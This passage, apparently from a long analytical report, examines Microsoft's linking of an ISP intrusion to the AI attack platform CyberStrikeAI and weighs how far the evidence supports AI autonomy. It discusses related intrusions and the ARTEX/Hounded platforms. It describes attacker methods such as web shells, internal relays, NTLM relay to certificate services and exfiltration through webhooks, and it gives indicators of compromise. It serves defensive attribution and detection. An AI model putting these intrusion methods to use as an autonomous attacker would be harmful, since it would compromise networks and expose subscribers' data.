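Faisal writes that the compromised hosts communicated with both the address and the domain, while The Hacker News mentions communication only with the address. The difference matters to defenders searching old records. A machine normally looks up a domain's address before contacting it, and many organisations log these lookups. If the attackers' programs contained only the numerical address, a search of those logs for internet-money[.]xyz would find nothing, even on a compromised network.

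The press accounts don't connect the address 78.47.123[.]137 to the console, so a defender who finds it in a log has reason to investigate but no reason to suspect CyberStrikeAI in particular. The address could have been a second control server, a place from which the attackers downloaded tools, or the source of the web requests that carried their commands, but these are guesses.

Microsoft published one hash for the web shell, although the attackers planted shells on three peer servers. The three files may have been identical, or Microsoft may have published the hash of only one. Either way, the hash does not identify the program that controlled the shell.

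The date of a match also matters. A machine that contacted 2.26.80[.]51 in late November may have been communicating with Hounded, and a contact from before CyberStrikeAI was installed there would not indicate CyberStrikeAI either. The press accounts don't give the installation date.

A search for 2.26.80[.]51 would miss machines behind the internal relay. ThreatRoundup advises defenders to set alerts for unexpected connections to the internet and for servers that start forwarding other servers' traffic or open new listeners.

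### What Microsoft concluded from the console

The Hacker News quotes Microsoft as saying that the console "links the operation" to the attackers' copy of CyberStrikeAI. That statement covers the operation as a whole, not each action or how the operator and the AI divided the work.

Microsoft does not claim that CyberStrikeAI sent the query that joined subscribers' names to the locations of their connections. The attackers might have sent it with another program on the same server or from a different machine.

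The console shows only that the attackers had CyberStrikeAI available on a server that the ISP's machines contacted. Some press accounts say the attackers also used it. Decipher writes that Microsoft's analysts "saw an adversary using the CyberStrikeAI framework" to speed up the attack, and ThreatRoundup writes that the operator used CyberStrikeAI to drive the activity on the ISP's servers. Both may be right, since people who set up such a platform during an intrusion probably mean to use it.

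Faisal also reports that Microsoft's evidence does not establish a continuous end-to-end command-and-control session, in which CyberStrikeAI would stay in contact with programs on the ISP's machines throughout and the attackers' commands would travel over that connection. Faisal paraphrases this caveat, and a short article from a small outlet would be weak support by itself. However, the caveat fits Microsoft's quoted statement, because a complete record of such a session would have shown how the attackers performed at least some of their actions.

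It also fits the way the attackers got in, because an attacker can send web requests to a PHP application or a web shell from any machine. The press accounts don't give the address the requests came from. The queries at seven minutes and the web shells at 13 minutes are the best-documented parts of the intrusion, and the attackers may have carried out both from a server that had never run CyberStrikeAI.

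Microsoft's description of the timing makes this less likely. Decipher quotes Microsoft as writing that "all of this happened within a few hours, from the first recovered console contact". Read literally, this puts the first contact with the console before the queries and the web shells, or at about the same time. The attackers would then have been using the server from the beginning, not only after they had programs on the peer servers. "Contact" could describe traffic in either direction, so the phrase may also mean that 2.26.80[.]51 sent the web requests. That would connect the console much more closely to the early commands.

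From the ISP's side, Microsoft could observe only that the servers contacted an address where a CyberStrikeAI console was running. Saying that they contacted the console itself is an interpretation. The console is a web page that a person opens in a browser, and the attackers' programs on the servers would have had no reason to use it. If those programs were communicating with CyberStrikeAI at all, they would have connected to the part of it that accepts connections from implants, which may use a different port.

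### Other explanations for the same facts

The published facts don't completely exclude any of the main alternatives, but they make some of them unlikely.

CyberStrikeAI may have shared the server with other tools, and the traffic may have belonged to one of those. Attackers do use the same infrastructure for several purposes. For example, researchers at CtrlAltIntel found that a group called WhiteArmor ran ARTEX on the same rented infrastructure as its original public website (cited in BushidoToken, 2026, *Top Ransomware Gangs & AI Pentesting Tools*). A machine that contacted that infrastructure might have been under ARTEX's control, or someone might just have used it to open the website.

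The press accounts of the ISP case don't give the ports that the compromised machines contacted, so another tool may have controlled them. That would be unlikely if they had contacted a port on which CyberStrikeAI was listening for implants. If the port belonged to a different control program, the console would show only that the attackers also kept CyberStrikeAI on the server.

The operator could also have worked manually through the same server, as Microsoft acknowledges in its statement. The operator could have used CyberStrikeAI's terminal without starting an agent, or logged in to the rented server and used its ordinary command line while CyberStrikeAI was idle. In either case, the ISP's machines would have exchanged traffic with the same address.

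It is less likely that the console was observed at a different time from the traffic. ThreatRoundup reports that the address was serving the console at the time of the traffic, and Microsoft's phrase "console contact" implies the same. If the ISP's machines had instead contacted 2.26.80[.]51 in June, when a different control program was running there, and Microsoft had first looked at the web page in October, the console would be weak evidence of which software was behind the June traffic.

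If that is correct, there was no long gap between the traffic and the observation of the console. Outsiders can't check this because the press accounts don't date either one, and visiting the address no longer helps because the attackers have replaced the console. The replacement shows that Microsoft's identification doesn't rest on a visit to the address in December, so someone must have recorded the console while it was still there.

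An imitated interface could mean two things. The first is a modified copy of CyberStrikeAI. The Hacker News found independent forks of the program, and the maintainer of one could keep the familiar pages while rewriting the code behind them. Other AI attack platforms also have descendants. Shadowserver notes that two of the 15 platforms in its scans, AntiFox and ScopeWeaver, derive from ARTEX. If the attackers were running a fork, Microsoft would still have been right to link them to CyberStrikeAI, but Ed1s0nZ's description of the original might not match what their version could do.

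The other kind of imitation is a fake page with no working platform behind it. An attacker who put one up to mislead investigators would gain little, because the name doesn't point to anyone in particular and the page would attract scanners' attention. A security researcher might put one up as a decoy, but then the ISP's compromised servers would have had no reason to contact it. The published facts don't strictly rule out a fake page, but a real console explains them much better.

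### Records that would strengthen the link

The best evidence would be CyberStrikeAI's database from the attackers' server, compared with the logs from the ISP's machines. For example, the database might hold a tool call at 14:03:07 that sent a command to a web shell on a peer server, and the peer server's logs might show the same command running a second later. A few dozen such matches would leave almost no doubt that CyberStrikeAI had sent the commands. The conversation saved with each call would also show whether an agent or a person had chosen that call. The press accounts don't report that Microsoft obtained this database.

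Task IDs could make the matching easier. The attackers' commands at the ISP carried these IDs, which group commands by task. If the same IDs appeared in the database, investigators could match whole batches of commands even where the clocks on the two machines were out of sync.

Investigators have obtained attackers' files in other cases. The security company SOCRadar found an exposed server from which attackers had used two other AI tools, Strix and Cairn. SOCRadar's *AI Agents Breach Payment Processors* (2026) describes how the attackers broke into three payment processors and stole 737,793 cards and more than four million records. SOCRadar could therefore link the tools to the thefts. In the ISP case, Microsoft's published evidence links CyberStrikeAI to the victim through network traffic.

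The ISP's web server may also have logged the source of each request to the PHP application. If the requests that carried commands came from 2.26.80[.]51, that would connect the server with the console to the first minutes of the intrusion as well as to the traffic that left the network. The native executables may also contain the address, port and encryption key they used, which investigators could compare with the way CyberStrikeAI communicates with its implants.

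*CyberStrikeAI hit AWS*, published by Elastic, a software company with a security research team, shows how detailed such records can be. It includes the log of a 16-day CyberStrikeAI intrusion into four accounts on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The intrusion involved eight identities, the logins that people and programs use to act in an account. The log shows 56 requests within 141 milliseconds. No person could type that fast, so a program must have sent them, but an ordinary script could have done so as easily as an AI agent.

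Old internet scans could help establish the timing. Shadowserver labels each address where it finds an AI attack platform and shares the data in daily reports. If one of those reports listed 2.26.80[.]51 as a CyberStrikeAI server, it would provide a dated observation from an organisation other than Microsoft. The public can't check this, because Shadowserver's open dashboard has no data on individual addresses. Shadowserver had only recently begun these scans when it described them on 25 November, and the attackers may already have switched to Hounded by then.

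## What the attackers' behaviour shows about the use of AI

Evidence of what the AI did has to come mainly from the commands themselves, because the console at 2.26.80[.]51 would have looked the same whether agents or a person sent them. Microsoft found that the attackers kept changing their methods after seeing a result. The Hacker News sorts these changes into six areas and treats them as typical of attacks that use AI.

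### Six areas in which the methods changed

When database logins failed, the attackers changed the account, the routing settings and the service name, which identifies the database to connect to on an Oracle server. A wrong service name can make a login fail even when the password is right, so trying more passwords would not always have helped.

The attackers first collected the application's configuration and the database's schema, which describes its tables and columns. They then counted records, took samples and joined tables. Each step depended on the one before, because joining two tables requires knowing which column they share.

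During internal discovery, the search for other machines and services inside the network, the attackers repaired a parser (code that picks out particular items from text) so that it could handle differences in case and spacing, and several addresses in one entry. Suppose the parser was written to read "host=10.0.0.5" and was given "HOST = 10.0.0.5, 10.0.0.6". The original version might have found nothing, while the repaired one would have returned both addresses. The attackers also reused discoveries from one task in others.

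The tool development included a custom client, a program for communicating with network-management services. The attackers tested it against a simulated reply on the local machine. Such a test can reveal mistakes without sending network traffic that a defender might notice. Whoever wrote the test also expected that the client might not work, rather than only reacting after it failed.

The attackers changed how they moved to other machines once they had found an upload handler that accepted a PHP shell, and used the same path on several servers. When outbound connections failed, they looked for a peer server with different network access and set up the relay there. This suggests they had worked out, or guessed, that the network was blocking the connections and that their own programs were not at fault.

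Of these changes, the repaired parser and the custom client are the best evidence against a fixed script, though a programmer could have written both. A prepared script can try another account, port or server from a list. Repairing a parser is harder to automate in advance because someone or something has to read the output and understand what the code missed.

Microsoft's examples are also a selection. The press accounts don't give the total number of failed attempts or how often the attackers repeated a failed command unchanged. Twenty changes of method would suggest close attention to results if there were 25 failures, but not if there were 500.

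### The database probe

In one case reported by Decipher, the attackers were probing Oracle listeners, the programs that accept connections to Oracle databases. After a failed attempt, the packet offset changed from 26 to 28 bytes and the timeout from six to eight seconds.

A packet is a block of data sent over a network, and an offset is the distance from a starting point, often the beginning of the packet, to an item in it. If an item starts at byte 28 and a program looks for it at byte 26, the program reads the wrong data. The timeout is how long the probe waits for an answer. A reply that took seven seconds would have come too late for the first version of the probe but in time for the second. Decipher doesn't report which item the offset referred to or whether the second attempt worked.

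An AI agent would explain the change well. It would receive the output of the failed probe, infer that the data was misaligned or the reply late, edit the two numbers and run the probe again. Decipher describes CyberStrikeAI's agents as working this way, and lists packet offsets and timeouts among the settings they revise. However, Decipher may have taken those examples from Microsoft's account of this intrusion, so the match may not be independent evidence.

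A fixed script could easily have lengthened the timeout, since many programs wait longer after each failure. It could have changed the offset only if its author had foreseen the problem and supplied other values to try. The records might then show a regular series such as 24, 26, 28 and 30. Two values are too few to rule out such a series, but The Hacker News reports that the attackers also revised the limits on the probe's output. A script could have been written to vary all three settings, but that seems the least likely explanation.

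The change could about as easily be the work of a skilled person as of an agent. Misplacing an item by two bytes is an ordinary mistake in code that reads packets, and a programmer could correct it by comparing the reply with the expected format. Raising a timeout from six seconds to eight is also an ordinary choice for a person.

The time between the two attempts would help distinguish these explanations. Suppose the first probe stopped at 10:00:06. If the revised one started at 10:00:15, a person would have had nine seconds to read the output, find the mistake, edit the code and run it, which is barely possible without a second version ready. If it started at 10:04, a person could have done the work unaided, or pasted the error into a chatbot and run the corrected code. The press accounts don't give the interval.

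The two articles also disagree about who made the change. Decipher writes that "the agent" adjusted the offset and the timeout, while Antipov writes that the operators reworked their network code, changing the packet offsets, the timeouts and how the code read addresses. Neither article's wording is good evidence of who made the change, because both draw on the same Microsoft post, and Microsoft said that its link to CyberStrikeAI did not show how each action was performed.

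### Speed and parallel work

Fadda treats the speed as a sign of AI, writing that 13 minutes is the pace of an attack orchestrated with a model's help and not of a hacking group with years of experience. Figures from other intrusions make that doubtful. Aviatrix, a cloud security company, cites CrowdStrike's figures for "breakout time", the period between the initial intrusion and the first move to another machine. The average is 29 minutes, and the fastest breakout took 27 seconds.

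The attackers at the ISP had shells on three peer servers within 13 minutes of the first command Microsoft recovered, less than half the average time. The comparison is rough, because the break-in may have happened well before that command. On the other hand, the attackers may have reached the first of the three servers much sooner than 13 minutes. The average may also include attackers who used AI, so it does not show how fast people work without it.

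A very fast attack is better evidence of automation than of AI. A script that already contains the right passwords and addresses can move between machines in seconds, faster than an agent that has to wait for a language model after each result.

A script loses this advantage when something unexpected happens, and a person usually needs time to find the fault. Fast work combined with repeated debugging would therefore be much better evidence of AI than either alone. It is unclear from the press accounts whether the attackers repaired the parser and the probe within the first 13 minutes or later. If they made all the repairs in that time while also querying the database and planting shells, it is unlikely that one person did the work unaided. A good programmer could manage the same repairs over several hours.

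The attackers' data collection, peer expansion and relay setup overlapped. An AI platform could have done this by giving each job to a different agent. CyberStrikeAI uses a single agent by default, so if it ran the three jobs at once, the operator had probably switched on several agents or started several conversations. A script could also have run the jobs in the background, but only if its author had prepared for each of them.

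People can also work in parallel. One person can upload a file while a slow database query runs, and three people could easily have handled three jobs. A shared notes file would have been enough for them to use discovery results from one task in another. A small team would be a less likely explanation if the records showed a dozen tasks advancing every few seconds, but Microsoft's description, as quoted by Decipher, names only three kinds of overlapping work and does not give the number of tasks.

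### Why this supports AI assistance but does not identify CyberStrikeAI

Together, the changes fit AI assistance better than a person working alone. The attackers wrote and revised code for one particular network while collecting data and extending their access. An experienced team could have done that without AI, but a language model makes custom code much quicker to write. A programmer might hesitate to spend an hour writing a client for a single victim, but a model can produce a first version in about a minute.

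This evidence can be explained without an agent that acts on its own. The FortiGate attacker AWS described asked models for plans and scripts and ran well-known tools. The ISP attackers could have worked the same way, pasting each error into a chat window and copying each correction back out. The logs might then show many of the same revisions, though probably with longer pauses between them.

How likely it is that the attackers used agents also depends on when the intrusion happened. VPNCentral's *Microsoft says hackers now use AI across every stage* reports that in March 2026 Microsoft judged that most malicious use of AI still involved generating material such as text and code. Microsoft had seen only early experiments with agents, not large-scale use by attackers. By autumn it was describing real campaigns. Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026)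 reports that Storm-3358, a financially motivated attacker, began using ARTEX against financial organisations in October. Agents would therefore be a more likely explanation for an intrusion in November than for one in January, but the press accounts don't date the ISP intrusion.

Even clear proof that AI agents did the work would not show which platform ran them, because agents generally run a command, read the result and try something else. Decipher calls ARTEX similar to CyberStrikeAI, so the ISP's logs might have contained much the same revisions if the attackers had used ARTEX from the start. If both platforms are equally likely to produce such revisions, the revisions are not evidence for one over the other.

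Attackers can also assemble a similar process from separate tools. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, found that an attacker it calls UAT-10147 used AI-generated playbooks, scripts and troubleshooting logic in attacks on web servers. The attacker's tools included PentestGPT, an AI assistant for penetration testing, and DeepAudit, which examines code for weaknesses. Even without CyberStrikeAI, troubleshooting logic could produce retries like those Microsoft saw at the ISP.

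Only the console points to CyberStrikeAI by name. The attackers' behaviour makes it more likely that they used the AI platform they had installed. But an analyst who already knows about the console may be quicker to attribute a corrected offset to an AI agent. A fairer test would be to show the same commands to someone who did not know about the console and ask whether AI generated them.

### What Microsoft concludes about autonomy

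According to Faisal, Microsoft assessed that AI assisted portions of the operation but said the evidence did not establish full autonomy. An intrusion would be fully autonomous if a person set the goal and AI agents chose and carried out every later step without further direction. ThreatRoundup also reports that full autonomy was not established, and adds that Microsoft thought AI had sped up the cycle of failing, adjusting and trying again.

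In its summary of the post by Maniath and Jasmin, Microsoft also says that "AI-assisted attacks accelerated Linux server intrusions". This claim about cause is harder to support than a claim about speed. It implies that the attackers would have taken longer without AI, which is a reasonable judgement given the number of revisions, but the press accounts don't include an estimate of how much longer. Measuring the difference would require a comparison with similar attackers working on a similar network without AI.

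The use of AI in an attack can range from a person occasionally asking a model for help to full autonomy. CyberStrikeAI covers much of this range because its user can require approval for nearly every tool call or for none. If an agent proposed the new offset and timeout and the operator approved them, the ISP's server would have received the same probe as from an unsupervised agent, perhaps a few seconds later. Even proof that CyberStrikeAI sent every command would therefore not show how closely a person supervised it.

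Records from an attacker's side can show more precisely how the attacker used AI. Trend Micro studied a group it calls SHADOW-AETHER-040, which compromised six government entities in Mexico between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. Leaked conversations showed that an AI agent had supported the group from initial access to movement between machines. Investigators have also examined ARTEX installations that attackers controlled. Chinese models, particularly the DeepSeek Flash family, were the most common in these installations, according to an FBI alert quoted by Decipher. The press accounts of the ISP case mention no such conversations and don't name a model.

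### Press accounts that go further

According to Decipher, the operation "autonomously configured a peer server as an internal relay", but no Microsoft passage quoted by Decipher or The Hacker News supports the word "autonomously". Microsoft wrote of "building an internal relay within minutes" and said that the operation "established internal relay paths after direct outbound attempts failed". Both times, Microsoft attributed the relay to "the operation", which could mean a person, an agent or both.

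The word also conflicts with Microsoft's caveat that the evidence doesn't show how the operator and the AI divided the work. If it doesn't, it can't show that the AI set up the relay alone. An agent may have done so, because these platforms can attempt tasks like choosing a server that can connect out. But a network specialist would know the same solution, and "within minutes" is long enough for a person to apply it.

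Decipher allows that a person may have guided the operation, but claims that the change to the probe shows "the orchestration of individual technical steps is performed at machine speed". The two pairs of numbers cannot show this without the time between the attempts. Decipher also says that agents retry "without operator intervention", but this describes what CyberStrikeAI can do, not what Microsoft saw the attackers do at the ISP.

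Fadda also goes beyond the evidence on the relay, writing that the attackers almost instantly solved a problem that normally takes manual analysis. Microsoft's wording was "within minutes". Faisal's headline presents the tool as the attacker ("AI Hacking Tool Breached an ISP"), although the article includes Microsoft's caveats.

*Microsoft Links Linux Intrusion at Internet Provider to AI-Assisted Activity* (Cerrudo, 2026) is more careful. Its summary says that Microsoft linked "infrastructure used in a Linux intrusion" to CyberStrikeAI, which matches the console evidence without saying who sent the commands.

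AIAIAI.FYI's *Microsoft* (2026), a short summary that lists The Hacker News as its only source, may understate the AI's role. It says that according to Microsoft there is "no evidence the attack was fully autonomous", but by Faisal's and ThreatRoundup's accounts, Microsoft said only that the evidence did not establish full autonomy. The parallel work and repeated corrections are some evidence that agents did much of the work, but they are also consistent with an operator directing or approving each step.

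## Seven other intrusions with similar traces

Microsoft found seven other intrusions in which the attackers' commands resembled those at the ISP, but did not link any of them to CyberStrikeAI. Microsoft did not name the victims, which Faisal lists as a university, a business school, a government body, a retailer, a national railway, a shared hosting company and a firm that handles both telecommunications and payments.

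The attack on the hosting provider may have affected many more organisations. On shared hosting, one server holds many customers' websites, so an attacker who takes full control of it can read all their files.

### Where the intrusions began and what the attackers sought

ThreatRoundup reports that the seven intrusions started from WebLogic, Talend, Node.js and PHP applications, so the attackers did not depend on a flaw in one product. WebLogic is Oracle's server software for Java programs, Talend moves data between a company's systems, and Node.js runs JavaScript on a server.

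From there, the attackers moved towards credentials, business data and identity systems, which control who can log in to what. One method was an NTLM relay, which abuses an old Windows login protocol. The intruder gets a Windows machine to start logging in to a server the intruder controls, then passes the machine's replies to the real target, which accepts the intruder as that machine. The attackers aimed the relay at Active Directory Certificate Services, which issues an organisation's digital certificates. An intruder who obtains a certificate this way may be able to keep logging in with it even after the organisation changes the account's password.

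The attackers also requested cloud-role credentials. A server in a cloud company's data centre can often request temporary keys to the storage and databases it needs, and so can an intruder running commands on that server. In other queries, the attackers looked for gift cards, probably at the retailer. Gift-card codes are easy to spend or resell.

Some data left the victims' networks through webhooks, which are web addresses where one program accepts data from another, and through ntfy, a service for sending notifications to phones and computers. Such uploads make attribution harder. An upload to ntfy's public server would lead an investigator only to ntfy, whereas the ISP's machines contacted an address that served a CyberStrikeAI console.

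### Labels, command style and retries

ThreatRoundup lists three traces that the intrusions share: the naming of the task IDs that label batches of commands, the style of the shell commands, and a quick cycle of trying, failing and fixing. A shell is the program that runs typed commands on a server.

An invented example shows what labelled batches might look like to a defender. At 02:14:05, the PHP process on a web server starts a shell for the first time and passes it one long line of commands. The first command prints "begin T07-dbconfig". The next three print the account name, list a folder and search a settings file for the word "password". The last prints "end T07-dbconfig". Four seconds later, a second line, labelled T08-dblogin, tries the password that the search found. The login fails, and a third line, labelled T08-dblogin-r2, tries the same password with another account.

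When several tasks run at once through the same web shell, the results may come back out of order, and labels let the sender match each result to its task. A person typing one command at a time has little need for labels, so they suggest automation, but not necessarily AI. Software that installs updates on hundreds of servers may label its jobs for the same reason.

Command style consists of choices that barely affect the result, such as whether to check the current account with "whoami" or "id", and whether to discard error messages or save them with the output. Each choice is common, but if a dozen of them appeared together in the same order at several victims, it would be unlikely to be a coincidence.

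The quick changes of method are the weakest of the three traces. Faisal adds that the attackers in the seven cases rapidly used the credentials they recovered and made tools for specific tasks, but other attackers do this too. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) reports that attackers used ARTEX to search GitHub for secrets that applications use to log in to organisations' systems. The attackers' agents then used the compromised applications to take further actions inside those organisations. An analyst who looked only for the quick use of found credentials could confuse these intrusions with the seven.

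How strongly the shared traces link the intrusions also depends on how Microsoft found the cases. If it searched its customers' records for labels like those at the ISP, every result would contain similar labels, so their presence in all seven would not be additional evidence of a link. A similarity that Microsoft had not searched for, such as the same unusual order of commands, would be better evidence. A search of customers' records would also miss organisations that don't use Microsoft's security software, so there may be more than seven such intrusions.

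### What the hunting queries search for

Microsoft published hunting queries for Defender XDR, its product for collecting and searching security records from an organisation's machines and accounts. Defenders run such queries to look for attacks that set off no alarm. ThreatRoundup reproduces them within four hunting leads, whose subjects indicate what the queries look for:

- the indicators of compromise from the ISP case, such as the address 2.26.80[.]51
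- labelled batches of shell commands started by an application runtime, which is the program that executes an application's code, such as PHP, Java or Node.js
- attempts to reach files of passwords and keys from within an application
- rapid bursts of commands, together with signs of an internal relay.

Only a match with the ISP indicators would connect an organisation to the ISP case. The other searches detect behaviour, and harmless software does some of the same things. For example, a website may start a shell to resize a photograph, and a backup program may read key files every night.

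A defender can reduce false alarms by combining the searches. A shell started by PHP is worth checking. If it also carries a task label, opens the database settings and runs twenty commands in a minute, the defender has good reason to disconnect the server. ThreatRoundup recommends the stricter rule of treating any shell started by PHP, Java or Node.js as an incident until someone proves otherwise.

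Searches for behaviour can remain useful after an attacker rents a server with a new address, because the attacker may keep using the same labels. But the labels may not last long now that Microsoft has described them. Attackers can remove them or choose names that look like the victim's own maintenance jobs.

Like the seven, an organisation that finds labelled batches in its records would have evidence of a similar intrusion, but would not know which platform, if any, had sent the commands.

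### Why Microsoft did not assign the cases to CyberStrikeAI

According to ThreatRoundup, Microsoft could not tie the seven intrusions to one console, one operator or one campaign, and they are not confirmed CyberStrikeAI operations. Knowing whether the intrusions shared a console might not show whether they shared an operator, since two attackers could use the same console and one attacker could run several. A shared operator might not mean a shared campaign either, since the same person could break into a university in one campaign and a retailer in another.

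The argument for attributing the seven intrusions to CyberStrikeAI would depend on the ISP case. The ISP's machines contacted a server with a CyberStrikeAI console, and the commands in that intrusion carried task IDs similar to those in the other seven. This argument works only if CyberStrikeAI produced the task IDs at the ISP, which Microsoft's evidence does not establish because it doesn't show how the attackers performed each action. If they sent those commands with their own script, similar task IDs elsewhere would suggest that the script was used there too.

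Having seven cases instead of one does not solve this problem. If the similarity has a single cause, that cause produced the labels in every case, so the cases are not independent evidence for CyberStrikeAI. If another platform produced the labels, all seven would be evidence for that platform.

### Where a shared style could come from

If CyberStrikeAI's code names the tasks, everyone who installed the same version would produce the same kind of label, which would explain the similarity. Ed1s0nZ's code was public for about a year, so analysts could test this by running a copy in a laboratory and comparing its commands with the victims' logs. A match would be evidence for CyberStrikeAI only if ARTEX and the other platforms produced different labels. It would do little to identify the operator, because hundreds of copies of CyberStrikeAI are in use.

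A different platform could produce a similar style if it used the same language model, because each model tends to write commands in recurring ways. Attackers also favour a few models. The FBI alert quoted by Decipher attributes the popularity of DeepSeek's Flash models among ARTEX's abusers to their capabilities, low cost and "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing". Those qualities would also appeal to an attacker using CyberStrikeAI, and DeepSeek is one of the services that Ed1s0nZ suggests connecting to it. Similar prompts would increase the resemblance. For example, if two attackers on different platforms both asked for numbered tasks with a report on each, the model might produce similar labels for both.

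The labels and the command style may also come from different parts of a system. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems*, by the security company Hunt.io, describes SecFlow, which an attacker used to divide work among specialist AI workers. SecFlow could switch between Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek without changing its task interface. If an interface like this created the labels, they would stay the same after a change of model, but the command style might change.

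If several intrusions shared the same labels but their commands were written differently, that would suggest one platform running several models, while similarly written commands with different labels would suggest one model running on several platforms. Microsoft found similarities in both, which fits one platform running one model, but also copied code or a single operator.

Copied code could spread a style among attackers who have never been in contact. Users had made more than 1,300 copies of CyberStrikeAI on GitHub, and its roles and skills contain written instructions that anyone can reuse elsewhere. Suppose an attacker writes an instruction to label every batch of commands and posts it on a forum. A second attacker could paste it into ARTEX, and a third could ask a chatbot for a script that does the same. All three would leave similar labels in their victims' logs.

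A single operator who reused the same set of instructions would explain all the similarities. The variety of victims does not rule this out, because an attacker who exploits any vulnerable application they find will hit many kinds of victim. The FortiGate attacker, for example, broke into firewalls in more than 55 countries.

The choice of victims is not evidence of a single operator either. Cisco Talos found that UAT-10147, an attacker who used other AI tools, also attacked web servers at government and educational organisations. An analyst who grouped cases by victim type and AI use could easily have added some of that attacker's victims to the seven.

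Details that separate attackers are unlikely to share would be better evidence of a common operator. Hunt.io's investigators connected five exposed workspaces to one campaign through a shared SOCKS endpoint, the address of a server that forwards traffic for other machines, which appeared in 120 file-content matches. They also found reused accounts and a direct link to a second-stage payload, a program delivered after the first step of a break-in. A common model or a copied prompt could more easily explain a similar way of writing commands than a reused account.

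Even traces from a single victim may come from more than one attacker. Microsoft's *One intrusion two cyberattackers uncovering parallel threat activity* (2026) describes two attackers active in the same intrusion. If a second attacker had been inside the university's network, an analyst who attributed all the commands there to one person would have compared a mixture of two styles with the commands from the ISP.

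### One linked intrusion and seven similar ones

In the ISP case, unlike the other seven, Microsoft also had the console, which is evidence from outside the victim's network and does not depend on how commands were written. Without it, the platform used against the ISP would be unconfirmed, as it is in the other cases.

It is therefore wrong to count all eight intrusions as CyberStrikeAI attacks. Faisal's article could give that impression because it introduces the other seven with "The ISP case was not a one-off" under a headline about an AI hacking tool. The same paragraph then says the cases could not be definitively linked to CyberStrikeAI or to the same attacker. ThreatRoundup writes that Microsoft has seen "the same habits" in seven more intrusions, which is accurate as long as readers do not assume the habits are unique to CyberStrikeAI.

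Microsoft did not rule out the use of CyberStrikeAI in the seven cases, so it would also be wrong to say that the attackers did not use it. If investigators learned that the rail operator's servers had contacted a CyberStrikeAI console during the intrusion, they could link that case to the platform on the same grounds as the ISP case, but they would still need separate evidence for each of the other six.

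## What Microsoft says and does not say about the operators

Microsoft has published very little about who attacked the ISP. It attributes the CyberStrikeAI console to a "threat actor", the security industry's general term for anyone who carries out attacks, from a lone criminal to an intelligence agency. The Hacker News reports that this actor later replaced the console with Hounded. According to ThreatRoundup, Microsoft did not name the operator or attribute the intrusion to any group it tracks. The title, summary and tags of Maniath and Jasmin's post don't mention a group either.

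### The change from CyberStrikeAI to Hounded

Hounded is a modified version of ARTEX, which works much like CyberStrikeAI. IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026) reports that ARTEX adds every result its agents obtain to a shared map of the target's machines and weaknesses. The press accounts of the ISP case don't describe how Hounded differs from ARTEX, so its author may have rewritten large parts of the code or only changed the name on the login page.

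The attackers kept the same infrastructure when they changed platforms, but the press accounts don't specify whether that means the address 2.26.80[.]51, the domain internet-money[.]xyz or both. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, warns that an address involved in an attack may later belong to a harmless service. If the attackers had given up their server in early November and the hosting company had rented it to someone else, Hounded would have no connection to the ISP intrusion.

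That is unlikely, because the stranger would also have had to install an AI attack platform. About 4,200 ARTEX consoles were visible on the internet in late November, or roughly one for every million IPv4 addresses. Even if they were a thousand times more common at this hosting company, the chance that a new customer was running one would be about 1 in 1,000. If Hounded also appeared at the domain, a change of customer would be even less likely, because a domain normally stays with whoever registered it until they sell it or let it expire.

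The shared infrastructure is good evidence that one group was behind both consoles, but weaker evidence that one individual was. Even if the server had the same customer throughout, more than one person could have used it. One member of a gang might have run CyberStrikeAI against the ISP and then given the server's password to a colleague who preferred ARTEX. The attackers could also have sold the server with everything on it.

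The attackers also seem not to have been very careful, because they kept the server. CyberStrikeAI was still running on it when the ISP's machines made contact, so Hounded probably arrived after defenders had contained the intrusion. By then the ISP could have had the server's address in its logs, and a cautious attacker would have moved to another server. They may have thought the ISP would not publish the address, or they may not have cared.

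It is unclear why the operators changed platforms. ThreatBook withdrew CyberStrikeAI on 26 November, but this did not force them to change, because installed copies kept working. The withdrawal also came near the end of the month in which they changed, so they may have done so before it.

### How many people use ARTEX

ThreatRoundup reports that Microsoft says the change to Hounded does not by itself link the ISP intrusion to other ARTEX activity. The number of ARTEX users is a good reason for this caution.

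A developer who goes by Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub in July 2026 and removed it on 8 October, after attackers had used it. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers then searched internet scans from 1 June to 24 November for its console. They found 8,427 consoles, of which 7,596 (about 90%) first appeared after the removal. The number of new consoles rose from fewer than ten a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after the removal.

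An English translation helped ARTEX spread. It appeared on GitHub the day Autumn-27 removed the original, and by 24 November users had forked it more than 6,900 times.

There are fewer operators than consoles. The researchers counted addresses, so they counted a console twice if its user moved it to another server, and many consoles belong to researchers and authorised testers. The total also covers almost six months. However, scans miss hidden consoles. Lake (2026) reported in *ARTEX* in early November that the internet-scanning company Censys had detected 1,465 exposed ARTEX hosts.

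Even with generous allowances for all this, the choice of ARTEX hardly narrows down who the operators might be. If, for example, one well-known group had been running 40 of the 4,200 consoles visible in the last week of the count, a console picked at random would have had about a 1% chance of belonging to that group.

Finding Hounded itself on a server used against another victim would be more informative, unless its author had shared the program. Recognising an ARTEX derivative is easier than identifying who is using it, because every build, including renamed forks such as ScopeWeaver, has the same favicon (the small icon in a browser tab). The FBI also suggests looking for the word "artex" in file names and in the text that a program sends to identify itself to websites. That search would miss Hounded if its author had changed the name throughout.

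### A tempting match with Salt Typhoon

Six days before Microsoft disclosed the ISP intrusion, its *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) named six groups that had abused the framework. One was Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group best known for breaking into American telecommunications companies. The ISP attacker also switched to ARTEX, but the shared tool and similar target are not enough to show that Salt Typhoon was responsible.

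The argument is weak. ISPs hold names, addresses and telephone numbers, which fraudsters and many intelligence services want. Salt Typhoon is also not the only ARTEX user interested in the sector. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that telecommunications providers were among the targets of Vapor Panda, CrowdStrike's name for a group it links to China. Microsoft knew that Salt Typhoon used ARTEX when it published the ISP case, but according to ThreatRoundup, it did not attribute the intrusion to any tracked group.

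### Storm-0940 and Storm-3358

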